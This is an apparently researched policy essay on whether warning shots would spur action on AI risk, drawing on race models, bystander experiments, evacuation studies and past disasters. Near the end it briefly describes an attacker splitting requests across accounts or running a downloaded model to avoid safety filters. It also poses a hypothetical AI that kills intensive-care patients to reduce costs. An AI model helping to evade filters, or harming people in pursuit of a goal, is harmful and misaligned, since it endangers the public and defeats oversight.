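The disagreement with Tan is mostly about how a rival would respond. Fear of disaster gives a country little reason to wait if its rival would deploy a dangerous system anyway, but it can keep both of them cautious if the rival would slow down too.

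### Danger and impatience

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that care more about future profits are more willing to pace themselves. But Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that danger makes people less patient. People who may die soon have less reason to invest in the future. Those who care about their descendants still have some reason, but extinction would remove it by killing the descendants too.

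If the population stays the same size and M is the yearly risk of extinction, each year of waiting multiplies the value of a future benefit by 1 − M. A benefit of 100 in thirty years is worth about 97 now if M is 0.1%, but only about 40 if M is 3%. A warning that raises people's estimate of M could therefore make them less willing to pay for measures against extinction that take decades to work.

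Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, for a measure that people believe will lower the risk, but the size of the reduction matters. With a steady risk of 3% a year, humanity can expect to last about 33 years. Cutting the risk to 2.9% adds only about one year, while cutting it to 0.1% adds more than 950. A warning is therefore more likely to motivate people if it comes with a remedy that would nearly end the danger. The paper works out how people who reason this way should discount the future, but it doesn't test whether real people become less patient after hearing a warning.

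### Rational players, fixed payoffs and no government

In most of these models, each player knows its payoffs and acts as a single decision-maker, unlike real governments. Roussel and colleagues point out that presidential elections every four years can lead an American administration to favor short-term choices over the country's long-term interest. A president whom voters would blame for falling behind China next year, but not for a disaster in ten years, might race even when the country would do better to pause. The payoffs also leave out the embarrassment that Yudkowsky and Grace described.

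Payoffs also change during a race. Abraham and colleagues note that haste could cause small accidents and a public backlash, which would reduce the advantage of coming first. They extend their model over many rounds, with countries earning ordinary returns from AI until AGI arrives. Suppose coming first is tempting enough that hurrying gains 2 and loses 1, as in the earlier example. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, careful development is stable as long as it earns a country at least 0.12 more per round than hurrying alone would. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn more than 1 extra per round.

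News that AGI is close therefore makes restraint harder for countries that want the prize more than they fear the danger. If they put the harm from hurrying at 3, the same news makes restraint easier. The alarm Yudkowsky had in mind, a sign that AGI is near, could slow the race or speed it up, depending on what people already believed about the danger.

A government able to punish developers could end the prisoner's dilemma between two companies. In the version where a company that continues alone gets 4, a fine of slightly more than 1 for continuing makes pausing the better choice whatever the rival does. But Tan's players are countries, and no authority above them can collect a liability or make the winner share, so they would have to agree on both beforehand and check that each complied. Tan warns that checking can backfire near the end of the race. Proof that a rival is years away lets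 the leader take its time, but a country that sees its rival about to deploy may rush to deploy an unsafe system first.

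## Experiments on people who see smoke or hear an alarm

Experiments show that people often fail to recognise a warning when other people are present, although formal models mostly assume that they will recognise it. The best-known example is the smoke experiment that Yudkowsky relied on and Grace reinterpreted.

### The smoke-filled room

For *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Latané and Darley invited male students at Columbia University to an interview about life at an urban university. While the students filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room, whitish smoke began to puff through a small wall vent. The researchers watched through one-way glass and ended the session if nobody had reported the smoke within six minutes of noticing it. By then the smoke made it hard to see.

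Of the 24 students who waited alone, 18 (75%) reported the smoke, and half of the 24 did so within two minutes. Ten others each sat with two actors, who looked at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing. Only one of the ten reported it. The other nine coughed, rubbed their eyes and waved the fumes away, but kept working on the questionnaire. The researchers also tested eight groups of three ordinary students, and somebody reported the smoke in three of the groups.

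If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, the chance that at least one would report it would have been 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The actual figure was 38%, so smoke was less likely to be reported when three students were in the room than when one was. With only eight groups, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 76%, but even 76% is well below 98%.

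Some of the delay came before students had judged whether the smoke was dangerous, because those in groups took longer to notice it. Among students who were alone, 63% noticed the smoke within five seconds, compared with 26% of those in groups. Latané and Darley thought this was due to politeness, since people try not to stare around a room full of strangers.

In interviews afterwards, the students who had reported the smoke said they hadn't been sure it was a fire but had thought it odd enough to check. Those who hadn't reported it were also unsure what it was, but all had decided it wasn't a fire. They had taken it for steam, smog or vapour from the air conditioning. Two students, from different groups, thought it was a truth gas meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Most said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room.

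### Misreading the smoke or fearing to look foolish

Latané and Darley concluded that other people's calm had changed how students interpreted the smoke, which is a form of pluralistic ignorance. In Yudkowsky's version, the student suspects a fire but is afraid of looking foolish. That student needs permission to leave, rather than the better evidence that would help someone who had misread the smoke.

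The interviews support Latané and Darley's explanation, because the students who stayed said they hadn't believed there was a fire. But Yudkowsky thinks people mistake their embarrassment for doubt, which would produce the same answers. The students also had to explain why they had sat in a room full of smoke. A better test would give each student a button to press without the others knowing. Embarrassed students should press it about as often as students who are alone, and students who had misread the smoke should not press it.

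Two later experiments came close to this. Ross and Braband (1973) gave people a companion who appeared to be blind. When odourless smoke entered the room, which he couldn't have noticed, people reacted about as readily as they did alone. When the emergency was a scream, which he could hear, his calm held them back much as a sighted companion's did. He couldn't see them in either case, so the information in his calm explains the difference, and fear of being watched doesn't. In 1976 Latané and Darley used television links to control whether each bystander could see the other and whether the other could see them. Seeing the other person and being seen each reduced helping, and the two together reduced it most. So both explanations are probably partly right. A signal that makes it acceptable to worry about AI would help people who are already worried, but it would do less for someone who has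 concluded from their colleagues' calm that there is no danger.

### When bystanders do step in

The smoke experiment is an extreme case. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from five decades of research, with more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations. If 75% of people would help when alone, about 63% would help in company, a much smaller drop than from 75% to 10%, as happened when the students sat with actors. The actors explain part of the difference, because the effect was weaker when the other bystanders were ordinary participants who were free to react. It was also weaker when the bystanders weren't strangers, and when the situation was plainly dangerous.

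The result for dangerous emergencies matters most for warnings about AI. In an earlier experiment led by Fischer, participants watched a man become violent towards a woman. The Psychologist reported that when he was small and thin, 50% of people who were alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those with a companion. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44% and 40%. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, so they have less need to check other people's faces. They may also welcome company if they expect a fight. People should therefore be more likely to act on an AI incident with obvious victims than on a worrying test result, which is more like the smoke.

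Outside the laboratory, victims usually get help. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, and on average nearly four of the roughly 16 bystanders present did. Each extra bystander raised the odds of help by about 10%. The researchers found no significant difference between the cities, although people in central Cape Town feel much less safe. They counted a calming gesture as intervention, so the 90.9% includes attempts that failed. The footage also came from city centres full of bars, where some bystanders had probably been drinking.

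These results are compatible with the bystander effect because they concern the crowd as a whole, not each person in it. Liebst, Philpot and colleagues (2019), in *Social relations and presence of others predict bystander intervention*, observed 764 bystanders in 81 violent incidents in Copenhagen and found that each was less likely to step in as the number of others grew. Whether a bystander knew the people involved mattered more than the number of others. A victim can be likely to get help even when each bystander is unlikely to give it. If 16 people act independently and each has a 14% chance of stepping in, the victim has a 91% chance of getting help.

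Once a situation is dangerous, more danger doesn't necessarily make bystanders more likely to intervene. Lindegaard, Liebst and colleagues studied 80 filmed conflicts in *Does Danger Level Affect Bystander Intervention in Real-Life Conflicts?* (2022) and found that bystanders were 19 times more likely to intervene when there was danger than when there was none. They detected no difference between low, medium and high danger, though 80 conflicts are too few to rule out a modest one. If people react to AI incidents the same way, a severe incident may not move them to act much more than a moderate one, and advocates may gain little by waiting for something worse.

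### Bells, voices and staff

Fire researchers have found that people usually wait before leaving when a real alarm rings. Proulx (1994), in *Time Delay to Start Evacuating Upon Hearing a Fire Alarm*, observed drills in four Canadian apartment buildings with about 100 flats each. Residents took around three minutes on average to start leaving in the two buildings where the alarm was easy to hear, and more than eight minutes in the two where it wasn't.

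Some people don't know what an evacuation alarm means when they hear it, so it doesn't warn them. Members of the public usually took the standard evacuation signal for a busy phone or an alarm clock when Canadian researchers asked them about it, according to Construction Innovation's *Study shows low public recognition of the temporal-three evacuation signal* (2001).

Proulx and Sime (1991), in *To Prevent 'Panic' In An Underground Emergency*, compared bells with other methods in five evacuations of an underground station in Newcastle. They timed how long passengers in the concourse and at the bottom of the escalators took to start moving, and how long the station took to clear.

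| Method | Concourse starts to move (min:sec) | Foot of escalators starts to move | Station clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell only | 8:15 | 9:00 | 14:47 |
| Staff | 2:15 | 3:00 | 8:00 |
| Announcements | 1:15 | 7:40 | 10:30 |
| Staff and announcements | 1:15 | 1:30 | 6:45 |
| More specific announcements | 1:30 | 1:00 | 5:45 |

The researchers tried each method only once, and the staff may have improved with practice, so the smaller differences mean little. But the bell was clearly the worst. Announcements worked best when a controller, who could watch the passengers on camera, told them what was happening and which way to go. Managers of public buildings often hold back such details for fear of causing panic, a practice the researchers question in their paper's subtitle, "Why Not Tell People The Truth?"

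Trained staff can get people to respond to an alarm very quickly. Shields and Boyce (2000) studied unannounced evacuations of four Marks & Spencer stores. Customers started to leave after about half a minute on average, and many left because an employee told them to.

People also follow instructions that are wrong. On 11 September 2001, an announcement in the South Tower of the World Trade Center told workers that their building was secure and they could return to their offices, a few minutes before the second plane hit it. Two years later, an announcement told everyone to leave a county office building in Chicago during a fire, and six people died after being trapped in a smoky stairwell whose doors had locked behind them. *Occupant Behavior and Evacuation during the Chicago Cook County Administration Building Fire* (Proulx and Reid, 2006) found that 85% of the occupants who answered a survey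 had received fire training, but only 20% understood the evacuation procedure. A clear order from someone in charge gets people moving, but someone has to check beforehand that the exit doors will open.

### Alarms that turn out to be false

The earlier calculation of what an alarm is worth assumed that people respond to the hundredth alarm as they did to the first. Tornado warnings can test this assumption, because about three-quarters of American ones are false. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 by how often recent warnings in the same area had been false. Where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed between 12% and 29% more people than a similar one elsewhere, and injured between 14% and 32% more. The paper concluded that the weather service couldn't reduce casualties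 just by warning more readily, because the extra false alarms would cause about as many deaths as the extra detections prevented.

Surveys suggest that false alarms matter less. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) questioned 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that the actual share of false alarms in a county didn't predict whether its residents took shelter. Residents didn't know the share and thought warnings were more accurate than they were. Dow and Cutter (1998) found that an unnecessary evacuation for Hurricane Bertha in 1996 had little influence on whether South Carolina residents left for Hurricane Fran less than two months later. Deaths are better evidence than survey answers, since people may not do in a storm what they tell a researcher. But areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier there, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

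Alarms that go off all day are a clearer problem. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses in a children's hospital, where only 13% of alarms in intensive care and 1% on an ordinary ward required action. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when they had heard more needless ones in the previous two hours. An employee who checks automated alerts about AI agents has a similar job, but a minister who hears one serious warning a year is more like the residents of South Carolina, who judged the second hurricane on its merits.

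### Danger with a known edge

In the experiments so far, the danger came from outside the group, and people only had to escape it or help someone else. Avoiding a disaster that a group would cause by its own actions is harder, because everyone has to give something up. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty*, studied this with groups of ten students playing for real money.

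Each of the ten players had ten chips that cost 10 cents each to contribute and ten that cost €1 each. Each player received 5 cents for every chip anyone contributed. If the group contributed fewer than 150 of its 200 chips, each player lost €15. The players could propose a target and make pledges, but neither was binding.

A fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6. If the other nine players had contributed 135 chips in total, the tenth saved €15 by contributing 15 more, so contributing was worthwhile as long as the others did too. Eight of the ten groups reached the threshold.

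The researchers then made the threshold uncertain, anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Above 100, each extra chip reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to each player, or 20 cents with the bonus. Contributing an expensive chip therefore gained the group €2 but left the contributor 80 cents worse off, which made the game a prisoner's dilemma. Players proposed ambitious targets, but they pledged less than they proposed and contributed less than they pledged, and disaster became almost certain.

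When the threshold stayed at 150 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, groups did about as well as when the loss was known. Mengesha writes that uncertainty about a threshold's consequences also makes cooperation collapse, but in this experiment only uncertainty about the threshold's location did.

Reducing the uncertainty helps only if the range of possible thresholds becomes narrow enough. By the same arithmetic, a player gains from giving an expensive chip only if that range spans fewer than about 16 chips, so cutting it from 100 chips to 50 would not make giving worthwhile. In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg tried several ranges and found a similar sharp divide. Groups often avoided disaster when the range was narrow but almost always failed when it was wide.

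Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before people lose control of it, and the estimates span a wide range. Companies chose the thresholds in their own safety policies, and nothing drastic necessarily happens just beyond them. Governments could make a threshold sharper by guaranteeing a heavy penalty for crossing a line that everyone can see, even if the line is somewhat arbitrary. The size of the disaster could matter too. In the experiment, a loss of more than €95 would have made giving worthwhile even with the widest range. Extinction is certainly a large enough loss, but a developer would also have to believe that its own restraint made a real difference to the risk.

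### Companies and states

The smoke room is a poor model of the people who run AI companies. The students didn't know what the others thought, whereas the company leaders who signed the statement on extinction risk know one another's fears. If embarrassment were the main thing keeping them from acting, they should have acted once they had signed. A student who left the room also lost nothing to those who stayed, while a company that pauses may lose customers, investors and staff to its rivals.

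Legislators, civil servants and ordinary employees are closer to Latané and Darley's students, because many of them are unsure what they are seeing and take their cue from others. They may also assume that somebody better qualified is dealing with it. *Bystanders’ willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest* reports that people were less willing to help a patient when someone more competent seemed to be present. Similarly, a small country could assume that the United States is dealing with a danger from AI, and a regulator could assume that the developers' own safety teams are.

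Unlike three strangers in a waiting room, an organisation can appoint the kind of fire warden that Grace suggested. The evacuation research suggests that a warden helps a good deal, provided they don't have to deal with hundreds of false alarms a day. Lawyers could discourage warnings by advising staff not to put suspicions in writing, or encourage the company to take them seriously by telling directors that it will be liable if it ignores one.

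Having years to decide instead of six minutes should help, since an organisation can investigate a doubtful sign before acting on it. The students who reported the smoke did something similar when they went to find out what it was. But a long delay also gives people time to get used to a warning sign and find explanations for it. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show which effect is stronger.

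The findings on street conflicts apply much better to sounding a warning than to acting on one. A single employee who goes public can be enough to alert everybody, so a larger workforce makes a warning more likely, even if each person is reluctant. A pause, however, usually needs every leading developer to take part. If five developers each had an independent 90% chance of pausing, the chance that all five would pause would be about 59%, and each additional developer would lower it.

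## Past disasters and what they suggest about AI

The students in the waiting room had six minutes to react to smoke, while governments have had years to react to nuclear accidents, damage to the ozone layer and a pandemic. Governments' record is therefore a better guide to how states treat a warning. People who discuss AI often cite Three Mile Island in 1979, the ozone hole in 1985, Chernobyl in 1986 and COVID-19. In all four cases, someone had given a warning well before the event that made the news.

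### Three Mile Island

In 1977 the operators of an American nuclear plant mistakenly turned off its emergency cooling during a minor accident. An engineer at the company that had supplied the plant's steam system warned in a memo that the same mistake could be very serious under other conditions, and urged colleagues to send operators clear instructions, but they didn't. On 28 March 1979, thirteen months after the memo, the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania faced a similar accident. Cooling water was escaping through a valve that had stuck open, but the instruments showed it as closed. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the control room had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. The operators cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor's core melted.

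The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), which President Carter appointed two weeks after the accident, found that people in the industry and at its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), often raised and studied safety problems but didn't follow through. Someone had detected the danger, but the lesson never reached the operators who needed it.

The Three Mile Island accident did almost no physical harm. One estimate in the inquiry was that it would cause an average of 0.7 extra cancer deaths among the 2 million people living nearby, which means about an even chance that it would cause none. But it frightened people badly, and about 140,000 left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days before the accident.

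American reforms came quickly. Within nine months the industry had founded its own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, as the Nuclear Energy Institute recounts in *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. The new body inspected plants and compared their performance, which put pressure on the worst of them. Companies had a selfish reason to cooperate, since one company's accident could turn the public against every plant. The regulator overhauled operator training, stationed at least two inspectors at each plant and required immediate reports of significant events, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*.

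No treaty followed the accident, but some governments did try for one. *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), records that the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States proposed a convention on nuclear safety and emergency help. Members of the IAEA, which promotes nuclear safety and checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, expected a treaty to take a long time. They settled for voluntary guidelines, which the agency issued in 1984 and 1985. So the common explanation, that the accident exposed only American failings and left other governments nothing to negotiate about, is not quite right.

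### Chernobyl

The Soviet nuclear industry also had warnings before Chernobyl. Documents in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* describe shortcuts and many smaller accidents. In 1983, engineers starting up a reactor of the same type at Ignalina in Lithuania found that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the power instead of lowering it. Nobody corrected the flaw in time, and it contributed to the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986.

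The Soviet government didn't tell its neighbours about the Chernobyl accident. Other countries learned of it two days later, when a worker with radioactive dust on his shoes set off an alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, as Bowdoin College's *Chernobyl in the News April-May 1986* recounts. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, said nothing in public for 18 days. About two weeks after the explosion, his government agreed to send other countries' nuclear authorities daily radiation readings, but not to publish them, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Gaining Control at Chernobyl, Panel Says*.

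Then governments moved fast. Experts from 62 countries drafted two treaties within five weeks, as Watanabe recounts in *Multilateral conventions*. The IAEA's members adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion. One obliges a country to notify others of an accident whose radiation may cross a border. The other sets out how countries can request and give help in an emergency.

Much of this speed came from earlier work, since the drafters could start from the guidelines of 1984 and 1985. The IAEA already had Soviet and Western members, who might not have trusted a conference organised by the other side. The fallout also left no doubt about where the accident had happened.

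Governments also gave up little by accepting the treaties. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, pointed out in *Nuclear Power Safety* that neither treaty concerned the safe running of reactors or the prevention of accidents. Many governments, including the American one, opposed binding safety standards and international inspections as an infringement of their sovereignty. When negotiators later worked on a treaty about reactor safety, officials from 21 of 24 countries opposed international enforcement. The other three countries, which wanted binding technical standards, had no civil nuclear plants but were next to countries that did.

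That treaty opened for signature in 1994 and came into force in October 1996, ten and a half years after the explosion. It relies on countries reviewing one another's reports and doesn't refer to detailed standards (IAEA Bulletin, 1998). Within five months of the explosion, governments had promised to report accidents, but they took a decade to make even a loose promise about preventing them. At AI's recent pace, the length of task a model can complete would double a little more than once in five months and about 30 times in ten and a half years.

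### The ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which protects people from radiation that causes skin cancer. Manufacturers resisted regulation for about a decade, but the United States still banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In March 1985 governments signed a general treaty in Vienna that set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically each spring. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which aimed to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

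The protocol came 13 years after the hypothesis but only 28 months after the discovery. The discovery helped, but the UN Environment Programme, led by Mostafa Tolba, had already been working towards an agreement for years. DuPont, the largest producer, came out in favour of international limits in 1986. It did not yet sell a full range of substitutes, but expected to within about five years if regulation created a market for them. The Reagan administration disliked regulation, but its Secretary of State, George Shultz, accepted the evidence and pushed for a strong treaty.

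Governments also signed the protocol before the proof was complete. The measurements that firmly tied CFCs to the Antarctic ozone hole came out about two weeks later. Negotiators could accept this uncertainty because the protocol let governments start with modest cuts and tighten them as the evidence improved, which they did.

Money and trade rules kept the agreement together. The protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it. Poorer countries still objected to giving up technologies that had helped others grow rich, so in 1990 the members created a fund to help them switch. According to *Lessons from Ozone* (2026), the fund had paid out more than $4 billion by 2023, and China was one of its largest recipients and one of the countries that kept most reliably to the timetable. The fund made cooperation worthwhile, as shared gains do in the race model.

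### COVID-19

In 2005, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) rewrote their rules on reporting disease because of the 2003 SARS outbreak. South Korea learned more from MERS, a related virus, after handling an outbreak badly in 2015. Most other rich countries had no such scare in the years before COVID-19. South Korea changed its law so that officials could approve new tests quickly in an emergency, and it was testing widely within weeks of its first COVID-19 cases.

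COVID-19 caused between 15 million and 35 million extra deaths. Scientists responded quickly, and people were receiving vaccines within a year, but preparation for the next pandemic has been much slower. Governments agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty and adopted one in May 2025. The treaty has no means of enforcement, the United States stayed out, and negotiators left the rules on sharing pathogens for later talks. Governments have also done surprisingly little to stockpile protective equipment, clean the air in public buildings or monitor wastewater for new viruses.

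Politics explains more of the failure in the COVID-19 pandemic than ignorance does. Rich countries bought vaccines for their own voters first. The United States and China blamed each other for the pandemic, and their dispute over its origin gave each a reason to treat questions as accusations.

On the website If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares point to research that deliberately makes viruses more dangerous. They argue that even a remote chance that such work had just killed millions of people should have been enough to get the riskiest experiments banned. Few laboratories do these experiments, so a ban would have little downside. But as of August 2025 the research was continuing around the world with few restrictions, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it. They suspect that a ban may now be harder to get than before the pandemic, because the question has become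 partisan.

### Kingdon's window and the five conditions

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, explained in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why a shock changes policy at some times and not at others. He interviewed officials and others working on health and transport policy in Washington, and concluded that problems, solutions and politics develop largely separately, in what he called streams. A policy window opens when all three come together. Experts usually have a solution before a crisis happens, and they wait for a problem that will make people want it.

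Somebody also has to make the connection. Kingdon called people who do this policy entrepreneurs, and Tolba and Shultz are good examples. They have to hurry, because a window closes when the public loses interest, the officials in charge change, or a minor measure makes the problem look solved.

Comparing the four disasters suggests five conditions under which a warning leads to an international agreement.

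| Condition | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Ozone hole | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A capable institution already exists | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The cause is clear | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Disputed origin |
| Harm crosses borders | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Political interests line up | Partly | On reporting, not on inspection | By 1987 | No |
| A solution is ready | No | For reporting | Partly | Partly |
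| *Binding treaty* | *None* | *After 5 months* | *After 28 months* | *After 5 years, and weak* |

The table gives less support to the five conditions than it appears to. A capable institution existed in every case, so these cases can't show whether one is necessary. Five conditions that can each be present or absent also make 32 combinations, and four disasters can cover at most four of them. Political alignment is especially hard to judge because it is tempting to infer it from the result, such as by concluding after a treaty fails that the politics weren't right. To be useful for prediction, it has to be judged by something observable beforehand, such as whether the largest producer supports regulation.

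Chernobyl is the most informative case because after the same disaster, governments agreed to report accidents but not to accept inspections. The institution, the cause and the harm were the same for both. Governments had a text ready for reporting accidents and little to lose by accepting it, whereas inspections would have taken away some of their control over their own industries. The comparison suggests that it matters a good deal whether a text is ready and how much governments would lose by accepting it.

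### What other cases would show

Three Mile Island changed how Americans ran their reactors, though it looks like a failure if only treaties are counted. The guidelines and the industry's safety institute that followed it also helped shape the response to Chernobyl, and the institute became the model for a worldwide association of nuclear operators. A warning can therefore prove useful years later, after a second disaster.

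The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, but governments responded with a voluntary action plan and stronger peer review under the existing treaties, as the IAEA explains in *International legal framework for nuclear safety*. One reason may be that governments had already made the agreements that were easy to reach.

Sputnik is a worrying precedent because everyone took notice, but it led to competition rather than restraint. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* recounts that most Americans had been vaguely aware of Soviet advances in bombs and missiles, but the satellite's launch in October 1957 made them afraid and led to a space race. People can also agree on restraint without a disaster. Governments signed treaties on Antarctica in 1959 and on outer space in 1967 before anyone had fought over either.

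A list of past disasters also leaves out false alarms. In 1976 the American government feared an epidemic of swine flu and vaccinated more than 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and some of those vaccinated developed a rare paralysing illness. Someone who studies only real disasters will miss cases like this and conclude that officials should always have acted sooner.

### The window that ChatGPT opened

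ChatGPT reached 100 million users within about two months of its release in November 2022. It was a demonstration of ability rather than a disaster, but it quickly made AI a political subject. The open letter calling for a six-month pause followed in March 2023. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, most of the major figures in the field signed it.

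Kingdon's model fits what happened next quite well. The most durable law came from the European Union, where legislators were already working on the AI Act and could add rules for general-purpose models to it. The United States had nothing comparable ready. President Biden issued an executive order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where China and the United States signed the same non-binding declaration. Several countries also founded institutes to test AI models.

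The pause letter called for a solution that few governments were willing to consider. The statement on extinction described a problem without proposing a solution. That probably made it easier to sign, but ministers who fully agreed with it still had no specific legislation to introduce.

A treaty was unlikely, judging by the five conditions. No international body had both the technical knowledge and the standing among rival governments that the IAEA had, there had been no obvious cross-border harm, and politicians disagreed about whether AI was mainly a danger or a prize. Like Sputnik, ChatGPT also set off a rush to catch up, in this case among rival companies.

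### Eight tests for a warning about AI

Researchers who want a halt to frontier AI development have proposed eight criteria for judging in advance whether an event would work as a warning. The criteria are easiest to understand when applied to two events people often expect, a pandemic someone starts with AI's help and an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure.

| Criterion | Question | Pandemic | Attack on infrastructure |
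|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Will it happen? | Plausibly | Probably |
| Timely | Will there still be time to prevent something worse? | Perhaps not | Probably |
| Visceral | Will people feel it? | Yes | Yes, if daily life stops |
| Sudden | Will there be a single moment that everyone notices? | Yes | Doubtful |
| Unexpected | Will it change what people believe? | Yes | Only if unusually severe |
| Attribution | Will people believe that AI was involved? | Doubtful | Probably |
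| Backlash | Will they want less AI development and not more? | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Response available | Is a suitable policy ready, with people to promote it? | Depends on earlier work | Depends on earlier work |

The criteria, like the four links between a sign and a response, must all hold. They also explain why some alarming developments pass almost unnoticed. In April 2026 Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines, which would once have sounded like science fiction. But it followed years of smaller steps, and the press covered it as defence industry news.

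A pandemic caused with AI's help would be a poor warning about AI, mainly because it would be hard to trace to AI. Suppose an attacker asks several companies' models for help, using several accounts, so that no single conversation looks like a plan. Companies are most likely to keep the conversations that their safety filters flag as dangerous, but the filters would probably have blocked the attacker's conversations if they had flagged them. The conversations that helped the attacker are therefore the ones the companies are most likely to have deleted. A careful attacker would avoid the companies and run a downloaded model, whose developer never sees the conversation. Investigators would then have to work from the virus itself, which may not reveal its origin. Researchers still don't know for certain where the 1918 influenza began.

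Even if investigators correctly identified AI's role in a disaster, they might do so too late. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht observes that serious discussion of whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory began only years after it had killed millions. By the time an intelligence agency had traced an AI-assisted pandemic to its source, voters would be glad to stop thinking about the pandemic, and AI would have advanced. Leicht recommends investing in ways to identify AI's role quickly. This would help, but people might still respond to the disaster by wanting more AI.

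Attacks on infrastructure are easier to trace to AI. In 2025, Anthropic found and partly disrupted a hacking campaign in which its own model had done most of the work. In a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, the attackers' code changed so quickly that it was clear they were using AI. But after an attack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, investigators did not immediately confirm whether AI was involved.

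How much people notice a cyberattack has little to do with how sophisticated it is. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. The attack was technically impressive, but few people outside the security world remember it. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. They didn't touch the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution and paid a $4.4 million ransom. Drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved.

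Within three weeks of the attack, the American government had ordered pipeline companies to report cyberattacks, its first binding rule of that kind for them. This was a sensible response to the problem as officials saw it. If an AI agent had carried out the attack, they might have responded in much the same way. Leicht expects this because governments would deal with power cuts and ransom demands first and ask about the attackers' tools later, if at all. They would then strengthen firewalls but do nothing about the AI models.

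Developers also have an answer for anyone who blames the models. When Anthropic disclosed the 2025 campaign, it argued that the abilities that make its model useful to attackers also make it crucial for defence. The argument is somewhat persuasive, since defenders who refused to use AI would be worse off against attackers who used it, but it would become less persuasive if attacks kept succeeding anyway. But if a hostile state was responsible, the public would direct most of its anger at that state, and a government might conclude that it needed more powerful AI than its rival.

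### Whether to wait for a disaster

Many people who worry about AI hope that a small disaster will persuade everyone else before a large one happens. The founder of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a pause, finds this hope callous because it means looking forward to other people's deaths. It is also impractical. If an AI system running intensive-care equipment killed several thousand patients because it had calculated that this would reduce costs and suffering, the news would come from one hospital at a time. One hospital would blame a power cut, another a faulty software update, and lawyers would prefer whichever explanation protected their clients. By the time investigators found the real cause, much of the public would have lost interest.

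On this view, an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean. The founder had believed that no computer would soon talk like ChatGPT, and had a clear idea of what would follow if one did. For both reasons, the founder reacted strongly to ChatGPT and left a job in another field to campaign against AI development. People can be surprised by an event even if they have thought beforehand about what it would imply, so this view does not conflict with the eight criteria, which require surprise.

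Some readers objected that this argument addressed only a weak version of the hope. Someone who expects policy to change in sudden bursts, rather than through slow persuasion, might write proposals in advance, avoid losing credibility over demands that nobody will accept yet, and get to know officials long before asking them for anything. Both sides can accept this, because all of these steps come before the disaster.

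Leicht is more concerned that the first shock will be about the wrong thing. Developers try hardest to prevent the most serious harms, so the first scandal to reach the front pages may be about something more ordinary, such as a faked video that causes a stock market panic. Politicians would take positions and pass laws in response, and specialists in catastrophic risk might have little say. He compares this to France, which saw the danger from Germany in the 1930s and fortified its border, but German tanks went round the strongest fortifications in 1940. He advises specialists to form alliances now with trade unions and with critics of AI's present harms, whom politicians may call first.

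He also thinks that near misses don't count, since a test that catches a dangerous model may feature in presentations but seldom makes the news. The historical record only partly supports him. Three Mile Island was close to being a near miss, and it transformed the nuclear industry. The Cuban Missile Crisis killed very few people, and within a year the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. In both cases, though, the public followed the danger for days without knowing how it would end. People have much less to react to when a company announces months later that it quietly prevented a disaster.

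His claim that only the first shock really counts is also doubtful. The nuclear industry's response to Three Mile Island made it easier to respond to Chernobyl. But reactors changed little in the seven years between the two accidents, while AI might change beyond recognition between a first warning and a second.

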